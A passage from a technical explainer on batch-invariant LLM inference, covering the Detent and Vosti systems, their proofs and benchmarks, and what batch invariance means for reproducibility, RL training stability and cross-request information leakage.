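Detent builds a graph of these data and control dependences. If no path led from the batch to a selection point, the batch couldn't influence the selection, by the same argument as for ordinary programs. Paths do exist here, so Detent blocks them by replacing some of the values with constants, which it calls pins. Fixing all three selection points would work, but fixing `row` and `method` is enough, since a constant `row` also makes `tile` and `parts` constant. (Suppose the programmer has marked `n` itself as a value that can't be fixed.)

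A set of values that blocks every path is called a vertex cut. Detent looks for the cut with the fewest pins, because each additional pin multiplies the number of combinations it has to consider when searching for fast settings. To find this cut, Detent treats the graph as a network of pipes. The largest flow from the batch to the selection points equals the smallest total capacity that would have to be removed to stop it, and standard algorithms find both. Among equally small cuts, Detent prefers those nearest the selection points.

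For FlashAttention-3 on the language model Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values and 26 selection points. Only three of these selection points depend on the batch, and Detent pins those three. The cut is this small because Detent first simplifies the code using facts that don't change while the server runs, such as the GPU type. With only the most basic simplification, the cut would have 12 pins.

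In the mixture-of-experts layers of another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 selection points depend on the batch, but three pins are enough to fix them all. Pinning the row of the settings table fixes 14 of them.

Some constants are unusable because a kernel may work only under certain conditions. Detent tries the possible values and keeps those that meet the conditions on all the inputs it checks. It checks every input when there are few, and a fixed sample otherwise. The server checks the conditions again as it runs and stops with an error if one fails. So an unusual batch might interrupt the service, but it can't make the server switch to another kernel.

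Finally, Detent measures which permitted constants are fastest for the expected traffic. For instance, attention may still split keys and values, as long as the split points don't depend on the batch.

### How well does Detent work?

Xin and colleagues tested how much the load matters by giving SGLang the 1,319 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K test set. They ran the problems eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once, always taking the model's most likely next token. With SGLang's standard settings and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems. With Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 answers.

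Detent's output didn't change with the load as long as its constants stayed the same. Xin and colleagues also compared the probabilities of a request's first 16 output tokens across 26 situations that differed in things like the request's neighbours, its position and the amount of cached text. Detent passed every comparison on both models. Standard SGLang failed nine on Llama-3.1-70B and five on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

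Detent took 1.04–1.17 times as long per output token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. The largest gaps occurred on overloaded servers, where the queue kept growing. In two tests where each system ran within its own capacity, the deterministic mode still took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent.

These figures depend on choosing constants for the right traffic. In the worst case, processing long documents took 4.17 times as long with constants chosen for short chats as with constants chosen for long documents.

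The cut guarantees that the batch doesn't affect the selection if programmers have marked every input that depends on the batch. A missing mark would hide a path from the analysis. The guarantee also covers only kernels whose selection goes through SelIR.

Xin and colleagues tested the kernels' own batch invariance but didn't prove it, and they leave Detent's users to supply suitable kernels. This is hard because users can't tell from the source code which versions give the same results. In one model, two tile widths gave different results for 31 of 32 probabilities, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 tuned settings for the mixture-of-experts layers gave the same bits as the setting in SGLang's deterministic mode.

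### Proving that the bits stay the same

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves the invariance of the kernels too, as well as that of the software that schedules requests and manages the cache. It starts with a definition for the whole system. If two runs use the same model and configuration, and a request in each has the same prompt and initial state of the random sampler, then the outputs of those two requests must be identical up to the length of the shorter one. This includes every bit of the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

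Everything else can differ: the other requests, the batch size, how the server divides the prompt, and the cache's contents. The definition doesn't require the answers to be right, so an engine that always returned zeros or never answered would satisfy it.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, each of the four failed some comparisons of every kind. For example, vLLM's batch-invariant mode with FlashAttention-3 matched in 193 of 296 cases when only the batch changed.

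Part of the cause was that the batch could change the kernel's settings. Some of Gemma's attention layers read only a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 uses a text-length limit for the whole batch to decide whether to mask older tokens, and that decision also affects the tile size. Xin and colleagues had found both deterministic modes batch-invariant on their two main models, so a mode that is batch-invariant on some models may not be on others.

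Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues wrote, chooses its kernels and settings from the model and hardware alone. Its proof has two parts.

The first part covers the engine, which has about 14,000 lines of code, mostly for scheduling, caching and running the model. Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust, checks about 65,000 lines of proof. The central claim is that every cached key and value equals the one that the model would compute from scratch for the same text. If this holds before a step, it holds afterwards, because:

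1. The engine reuses a cached block only after comparing the actual tokens. A short code called a hash helps to find candidates, but a matching hash isn't enough.
2. It writes new keys and values only to places that no other request is using.
3. It removes a block from the cache only when nothing still refers to it.

The second part covers the kernels by comparing two runs, as in self-composition: one with any number of rows and one with only Ann's row. For a matrix product, each run adds up Ann's products tile by tile. The number of tiles depends on the length of her row and the tile width, not on the number of rows. Both totals start at zero, and if they agree before a tile, they agree after it, because both runs perform the same operations on the same bits. By induction, the final results agree.

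The proof doesn't require working out how any number rounds. By contrast, SentryWard's proofs use exact real numbers, so they can't distinguish one order of addition from another.

Attention needs an extra step because, if the server processes Ann's token together with later ones, the kernel may go through additional tiles that her token can't read. Vosti's kernel explicitly keeps the old total when every entry in a tile is masked, and the verifier proves that these tiles change nothing. In one of vLLM's kernels, by contrast, a fully masked tile can replace a stored maximum of −∞ with 0, which affects later rounding.

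A kernel that subtracted the batch mean would fail this comparison, so Vosti's proof rules out mixing in the mathematics as well as changes in rounding. It still depends on several unproved assumptions:

- The compiler and the GPU must work correctly. In particular, the GPU's matrix operation must treat a row in the same way wherever it lies in a tile.
- The program that translates kernels for the verifier must be right, and so must the handwritten link between the two parts of the proof.
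- As with the document masks, certain values in attention must be finite, which Vosti doesn't check as it runs.

In tests with seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower overall than SGLang's deterministic modes. Unlike Detent, it doesn't support multiple GPUs or mixture-of-experts models.

### Does it matter for reproducibility?

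A tiny rounding difference changes the text only when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, but one changed token can alter everything after it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

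Average scores are more stable than individual answers. In the GSM8K test, SGLang's accuracy with Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads, although 33 answers changed. Such changes may therefore matter little when a developer compares two models, but they may make it impossible to reproduce a particular wrong answer and find its cause.

Exact reproducibility also makes outside checks easier. If a server is batch-invariant, anyone with the same model, hardware and settings can run a request again and compare the results bit for bit. Without batch invariance, a mismatch could mean either tampering or a different batch.

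Choosing tokens at random can also let one request affect another. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with a fixed seed for each request. The output changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as always taking the most likely token. When they used Detent for training, they avoided this by allowing only one seeded sampling method.

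### Does it matter for training?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers and then learns from their scores. A fast serving system usually runs the model to produce the answers, and a separate training program recomputes the probability of each token. Rounding can make the two programs' probabilities differ. In one experiment, at most 47.7% of the tokens had exactly the same probability in both. When the trainer used the same kernels and constants as Detent, the probabilities matched for every token.

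Xin and colleagues also repeated a training recipe that others had found unstable. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent, it reached 0.843 by step 600.

The comparison used one run of each kind, on a training recipe chosen because it tends to fail. The result is evidence that rounding differences can destabilise training, but not that other requests in the batch were the cause, because the standard setup used different software for generating text and for training.

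### Does it matter for security?

Thinking Machines and Gond et al. both stress that these differences don't come from other people's data. If the batch affects Ann's output only through a choice among N settings, the same request from her can produce at most N different outputs in one pass, which can carry at most log₂ N bits of information about the batch. For example, a choice among 18 settings could reveal at most 4.2 bits per pass. In the deployment where all 18 settings gave the same result, Ann's output revealed nothing about the batch.

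The leaked information is about the batch's size and the lengths of its texts, not their words. But Ben's question affects the length of his answer, and therefore how long his request stays in the batch. Over many passes, Ann's bits could depend on what he asked, even if every pass satisfies noninterference for batches of equal shape.

Ben could also send extra requests to change the batch size, which might change Ann's answer where two options are nearly tied. This would give him far less control than a backdoor that copies data, because he could only switch between the few results that different orders of addition produce.

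Rounding differences can even hinder an attacker, as they may in the attack on shared quantisation grids. Batch-invariant kernels would remove these differences, so the attack could become easier if the server kept a shared grid.
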